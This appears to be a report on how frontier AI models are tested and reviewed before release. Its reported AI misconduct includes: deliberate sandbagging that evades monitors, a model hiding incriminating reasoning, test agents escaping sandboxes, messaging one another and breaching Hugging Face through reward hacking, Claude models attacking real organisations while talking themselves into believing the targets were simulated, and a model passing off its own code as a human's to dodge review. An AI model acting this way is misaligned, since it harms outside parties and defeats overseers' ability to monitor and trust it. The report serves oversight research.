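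METR (2026), an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. METR thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the test results. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The revised text says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

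The partial remedies either make tests harder to recognise or reduce the effect of recognising them. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks drawn from real work should contain fewer artificial clues, but they also contain fewer of the rare, high-stakes temptations that testers most want to examine. Anthropic tried suppressing Opus 4.6's internal awareness of being tested to see how it would then behave. The most complete solution would be a model that behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, but peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 falls short.

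### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It mainly threatens capability evaluations. Like poor elicitation, it lowers scores, but better prompts and more compute may not help if the model is working against the tester.

A model could underperform on a test because someone told it to, or because its training gave it a reason to avoid a high score. The evidence for the first is much stronger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes tests in which the company pushed the model to evade its monitors. Astra could underperform strategically without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

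These tests measured Astra's ability to underperform without monitors noticing, mostly when it was following instructions. They are not evidence that Astra hid its abilities in OpenAI's other tests, and the company found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But monitors are one of the main ways to check for underperformance, and if Astra can underperform without them noticing, the absence of an alert is poor evidence that it tried its best.

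OpenAI also found Astra's chain of thought less useful to a monitor than Sol's, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol. It attributes less legible internal traces to a design that does more of the computation out of view. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. On a hard problem, a model has to write out its working, which gives a monitor more to catch.

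Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found no sandbagging. However, it also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, the internal monitoring could have missed sandbagging.

Testers had better grounds for confidence a year earlier. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and judged strategic underperformance unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a second check, an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR warned that extending this approach to more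 capable models would take considerable work. Reviewing the reasoning is reliable only if the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. For the checklist to be useful, the developer has to know the answers and give them honestly.

Testers can also look for inconsistencies. A model is worth re-examining if it writes expert code in daily use but fails simpler exercises in a test of dangerous capabilities, or if it scores well below its predecessor on a single dangerous subject. This method works less well if the model underperforms slightly and evenly. OpenAI concluded that the field needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

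### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-6 Astra saturated several benchmarks, scoring too close to the maximum for them to distinguish it from a stronger model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning on which Sol had scored 7.8%, and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, up from 83.0%. Its score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose from 78.5% to 100%. Other benchmarks could still measure improvement, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 57.9%.

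A perfect score on a hard cybersecurity test is still useful evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. Astra also found two previously unknown security flaws during testing, and OpenAI classed it at the "Critical" level of its safety framework. But the saturated test cannot show how far the model's ability extends beyond it, or whether the next model is more dangerous, because an equally capable model and a far more capable one could both score 100%.

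The time horizons that METR publishes were meant to avoid this, since a horizon is measured in hours and has no maximum. METR's usual figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, not 80% of the time as in UK AISI's figures for cyberattacks, so the two are not comparable. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

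where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The method still needs tasks that the model fails. For example, if β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 92% of one-hour tasks and a model with a 48-hour horizon succeeds on 98%, a difference that a 100-task test could easily miss. On 24-hour tasks they succeed 33% and 67% of the time, and the difference is obvious. A set of mostly short tasks therefore gives a very uncertain estimate of the horizon for a model that completes nearly all of them.

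METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's tasks were nearly saturated by early 2026. Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is the difference between most of a working day and more than a working week. In January she had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she thought that was much too conservative.

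The long tasks were also less reliable as measures. In its January update, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. An error in those estimates directly changes the measured time horizon, and running the model more times does not reduce that error.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from METR's tests of public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for the task lengths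 in METR's original plot.

At that pace, new tests do not stay useful for long. Suppose the best models can manage tasks that take a skilled person 25 hours. After two doublings, or about eight months, models would manage 100-hour tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. METR could divide the work among many people, but it would have to find and pay enough specialists, and much of the test's useful life would be over before they finished.

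Models are less likely to reach the top score on open-ended tasks. In one METR task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, this is likely because developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and such training is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed.

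These results are relevant to the risk that models will automate AI research, since researchers must choose good questions as well as write code. A developer could reasonably cite them as evidence that models cannot yet replace its senior staff. But the scores depend on the taste of a few expert markers, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether a program runs. And a model that cannot choose good research questions could still speed up research a great deal by writing code for people who can.

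### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Tests of hacking ability usually take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where nothing the model does should affect the outside world. Testers instruct the model to break into systems and, as in other capability tests, turn off many of the usual safeguards, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection.

OpenAI's sandboxes failed in the summer of 2026, and several models under test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of this. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, each with a hidden piece of text called a flag to retrieve. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI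 model had ever solved, some of which may have had no known solution.

The models were supposed to work separately and offline. Many copies were running at once as agents, and some found flaws in an internal service for installing software. They used the service to reach the internet and to leave one another messages. Those stuck on hard exercises then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the exercises they discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had solved.

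OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The first message dates from 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand their significance, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had restored the messages and the internet access.

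Over the following days, the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it disclosed its role on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the control of AI systems, later investigated the models' behaviour independently.

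OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score. Training had rewarded some probing of this kind, and the agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible. Most of them already had the flag, but they had read ExploitGym's published grading rules, inferred that a flag alone would not be enough, and kept going. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only for the flag, so the break-in gained them nothing. That grader would also have counted a flag found by cheating as a success, so an unsealed test environment can make scores unreliable as well as endanger outsiders.

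Some of the agents read the messages, reasoned that the activity was unethical and left instead of taking part. Even copies of one model can behave differently in nearly the same situation, so a few well-behaved runs are weak evidence about the rest.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning during much of its training and most internal coding work, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left those protections out of the test by design, so it needed others in their place.

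### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude breached real systems belonging to a total of three organisations, and it attacked the same organisation in four of the six. The earliest run dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day, and made them public a week after the review began.

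In these cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which Irregular had built, was connected. Claude did not break out of anything, and Axios corrected its story, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, to make clear that the models had not "escaped". Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection. Nobody made sure that Anthropic's instructions matched Irregular's environment. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes Irregular as saying that such risks "will require closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem".

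The breaches went unnoticed for months because Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either. The July search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs and meant that the first breach had gone undiscovered for about seven months. A much wider search, through roughly 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

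The models in the first three incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It recognised that the system was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. It treated the real company as part of the exercise and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

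Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated, without ever seriously testing whether that was true.

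An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Once it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise, it stopped without being told to.

Anthropic was at first cautiously optimistic about this pattern, since the newest model had behaved best, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later assessment was less favourable. When researchers reran the internal model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had explicitly done so in about 1% of cases.

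More evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers inserted an unmistakable statement that the target was live, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to continue. A reminder about which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

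### What one run in 23,500 means

Six of the 141,006 runs had a breach, or about one in 23,500. If every run had that same independent chance of a breach, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. On that assumption, a developer could hardly be blamed for missing the problem before release.

The runs were neither independent nor alike. Four of the six breaches came from one exercise, whose fictional target had the same name as a real one. All six took place in one partner's environments, which had internet access they should not have had. In two of the three incidents, the model could not reach its intended target and looked for another. The runs that went wrong were also long, with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and involved three models with different tendencies.

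Suppose, for illustration, that only 100 of the runs combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't reach, and that all six breaches came from these. The breach rate in that group would be 6%, and about 50 runs of the same kind would give a 95% chance of seeing a breach. Another 70,000 runs of well-built exercises might produce none. Testers would therefore learn more from deliberately building different faults into exercises than from repeating exercises that work as intended. Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. It has since added one.

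The figure of one in 23,500 is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where customers are not asking Claude to attack anything and additional safeguards are running. It includes only the breaches that the first search found.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations while it tightened them, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

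Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the practices it applies internally. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution. The prompt should state which systems the model may touch. It should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because the statement "You do not have internet access" is false if someone has left a connection open. A monitor should watch each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

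OpenAI has introduced stricter isolation and now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models in all training and testing that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule addresses the kind of decision its on-call staff made in June. OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

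Live monitoring looks like the most useful of these changes, though its usefulness depends on what the monitor reads. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Separate monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated and this misled the monitor too.

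A sealed sandbox also limits what testers can learn, because real attackers have internet access and some evaluations need it to be realistic. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. A few weeks later Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files beyond it, which the company rated as low severity. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing its uncertainty after the summer's disclosures.

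Newer models do better on tests modelled on the incidents. In OpenAI's test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for a model connected to the real internet.

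## How companies review their own models before release

Deciding whether to release a model requires judgement as well as test results. A company's staff assess how much risk the results imply and whether the safeguards reduce it enough, and an executive then accepts or rejects their assessment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published procedures for this, and both had to apply them to difficult cases in the summer of 2026.

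### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, subject-matter experts write up what the evaluation and red teams' findings mean for each catastrophic risk, and colleagues look for weak points in the draft. Anthropic has published some of this exchange. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models very low, and Anthropic published the report with an internal review by two colleagues and an independent review by METR.

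The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of Anthropic's safety framework, then decides how a new model changes the company's latest assessment of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the officer's approval for relevant development and deployment decisions. The officer and the chief executive must approve the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes on its models every three to six months. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already impose. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

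OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the central role in reviewing models to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group uses a Capabilities Report from the testers to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, so the group cannot block a release itself. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

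Other employees have no veto at either company, but they can make an unwelcome finding harder to hide. Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 of its employees and accepts anonymous reports of breaches. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

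### Thresholds and required safeguards

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in one of them when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, under its framework it must "halt further development".

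Anthropic has four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. The third covers models with enough access and skill to sabotage high-stakes work, and the fourth covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up research. None covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for cyber ability and restricts access because of it.

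For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, the more demanding measures it thinks the whole industry should take. For the threshold on new biological weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security that could withstand well-resourced attackers trying to steal the model, a standard Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.

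Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one, the company reviews a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. The company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical levels for AI research.

OpenAI sets indicative threshold scores for its automated tests in advance, but the advisory group also weighs other evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. This is sensible, since a bad test should not decide a release, but it means that outsiders cannot predict the decision from the score.

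### Room to change the rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that unconditional commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

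The argument has some force, but every developer in a race can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but outsiders cannot hold it to that.

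Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic publishes a log of the changes.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, and that the revision divided safety experts.

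Companies can change the tests as well as the thresholds. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, it retired two of its three tests for Critical biological ability and added three new ones. Astra did not reach the Critical level on any of the four current tests. OpenAI published the results of the retired tests one last time, so readers can check whether the switch made a difference.

### Risk reports and safety cases

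A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe three arguments that developers of frontier models typically use: the model cannot cause the harm (inability), safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it (control), and the model is unlikely to try (alignment).

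Writing the argument out shows what it depends on. OpenAI cannot use an inability argument for Astra's hacking, because Astra can hack. It relies instead on refusals, monitoring and restricted access, and on tests in which the model stayed within its limits. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI uses an inability argument, because it found that Astra fell below the High threshold. This argument depends on Astra having performed as well as it could in the tests.

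OpenAI's sandbagging tests show that Astra could easily undermine such an argument. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of those GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately got wrong. OpenAI's inability argument therefore depends on its alignment argument, because the low scores are reassuring only if Astra was not hiding its abilities.

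Anthropic's Risk Reports closely resemble safety cases. Each one sets out how harm could happen, what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models pose a similar one. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all publicly released models and some that only staff use.

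Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. In it, the company revealed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). thezvi had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* credited Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. The classifier gap is also evidence that internal reviewers can trust a safeguard for months when it is not fully working.

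### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released this model in two forms in June 2026. Its hardest judgement about the model concerned new biological weapons, and the strongest evidence of danger came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them plant-disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

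Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise was too small to establish that. If all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair also had the model, so the exercise could not measure the specialists' advantage without it.

However, in a trial where five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper, every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely came up with anything new and sometimes carried out plans despite having noticed flaws in them. Anthropic also gave the impressive scores less weight because, it said, models tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests.

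It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It rated the remaining catastrophic risk as low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

Anthropic then restricted the model anyway. It had Fable 5 pass advanced biology requests, among others, to a weaker Claude Opus model, and it began setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access to Mythos 5's capabilities. These measures are close to those in the July version of its policy for a model that has crossed the threshold, so a different verdict might not have changed the release much. But it would have made another weakness, Anthropic's security, harder to overlook. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to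 the unrestricted model, for instance by stealing its weights. That falls short of the security it recommends to the industry for models above the threshold.

Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card, to "better track the threat model of concern". It had probably begun testing the model by then. This does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the result, but a company that wants outsiders to trust a close call should avoid changing the threshold so soon before making it.

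Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's safeguard against helping rivals build frontier models. Requests for such help now also go to an Opus model, and users of Anthropic's apps see which model answered.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's review of Astra began with tests during development. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

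As a precaution, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Earlier, after its models broke into Hugging Face, it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

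Meanwhile, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, because some of ExploitBench's answers might have been in Astra's training data. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

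On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for Sol. The release began on 3 September. The general version refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, and The Next Web reports that business customers get access only after an administrator switches it on. A small group of testers received the more advanced cyber capabilities first.

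OpenAI confirms that it delayed Astra's release and parts of its development. Astra launched less than four weeks after the first warning, but OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the safety work added.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI fully followed its framework. The framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the update. It paused the activities that failed its new requirements, continued with others, and on 28 August restarted its largest training run under stricter controls. OpenAI wrote these controls, which it could argue were the missing standard, while it had a model waiting for release, a situation that a framework agreed in advance should prevent.

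Even so, the finding led OpenAI to pause, at some disadvantage to itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. People outside the two companies could not readily tell whether the companies acted differently because their models posed different risks or because one company's managers were more cautious.

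### How outsiders rate the paperwork

Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

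| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because companies could copy governance practices from other industries without waiting for new science. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Most companies had almost nothing on looking for unidentified risks. It was often unclear who could veto a decision.

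Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, for example, rates the risk from misalignment as "low" in the summary but "very low" in a later section.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. Many of the judgements were also subjective. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% applies to the old version. The new version adds regular Risk Reports, which address some of the criticisms, but weakens the commitment to pause.

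*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The same was true across the industry. Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data.

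Simula's sharper complaint was that Anthropic reported declines in safety beneath reassuring headlines. Its main example was a UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. Anthropic's summary does leave out this result. The complaint is weaker on other points, because Anthropic openly mentions in the summary that the model responded worse to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Simula also lists attacks that hide malicious instructions in a model's input among the declines, but Anthropic reports mixed results there, including the best score so far on one outside benchmark. Simula also criticised a "covert safeguard" that reduced the model's performance without users being told, apparently the one that Anthropic changed after two days.

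### Inside knowledge and commercial pressure

Internal reviewers have evidence that outsiders would struggle to obtain. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release and drew on that experience when they judged that it could not replace senior researchers. In one case, the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Internal reviewers can also compare versions of a model during training and act quickly. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day of identifying it and could immediately stop the affected work.

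Internal reviewers also work for a company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to offer shares to the public in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had accepted less precise classifiers on Fable 5 "in order to launch Fable more quickly". This made the product more restrictive, because the classifiers blocked some harmless requests. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the strength of the companies' efforts would depend partly on market pressure. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, and Freedman thought that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

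Commercial pressure can easily shorten the time companies spend on testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. In its framework, published the same month, OpenAI similarly argued that it now releases models too often to study each one slowly, so it runs automated tests on all of them and deeper studies on some. This works if the automated tests reliably identify the models that need deeper study, which is harder when strong models score near the maximum on those tests.

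Anthropic has described a milder version of the problem. In a 2024 review of its first year under its policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the added risk to be minimal and extended the permitted interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may well have produced better tests, but it also allowed a model to change for twice as long before the company had to test it again.

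## How outside evaluators test a model

Outside evaluators have no product to launch, so they are freer than a developer's own staff to report a bad result. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. The developer also decides which version to give them, what to tell them about it, and how long they have to test it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, describes outside assessments as something its members can use "where appropriate" to confirm their own results, add an independent method or bring in extra expertise.

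### METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and published a dated log that shows fairly clearly who controlled each step.

OpenAI decided whether to invite an outside evaluator, and which one. METR could have refused, and it chose to look for two dangers: AI systems that make AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI systems that can acquire computing resources and keep running on them while evading shutdown. It left out weapons and the model's alignment. It also left out sabotage inside OpenAI, because assessing that convincingly might need much deeper cooperation from the company.

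OpenAI and METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI was sharing sensitive information, its communications and legal team required METR to submit its public report for review and approval.

OpenAI gave METR an early snapshot of the model on 4 November and a second one on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI said the second snapshot was final. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR had nine weekdays from first access to the preliminary report and could decide how to use them, but it could not control when a working model arrived.

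As with GPT-5, METR used an assurance checklist. It sent OpenAI the questions on 5 November, and OpenAI answered the most important ones five days later. OpenAI said, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. It published a summary of them, so if one later proves false, outsiders can see what OpenAI told METR.

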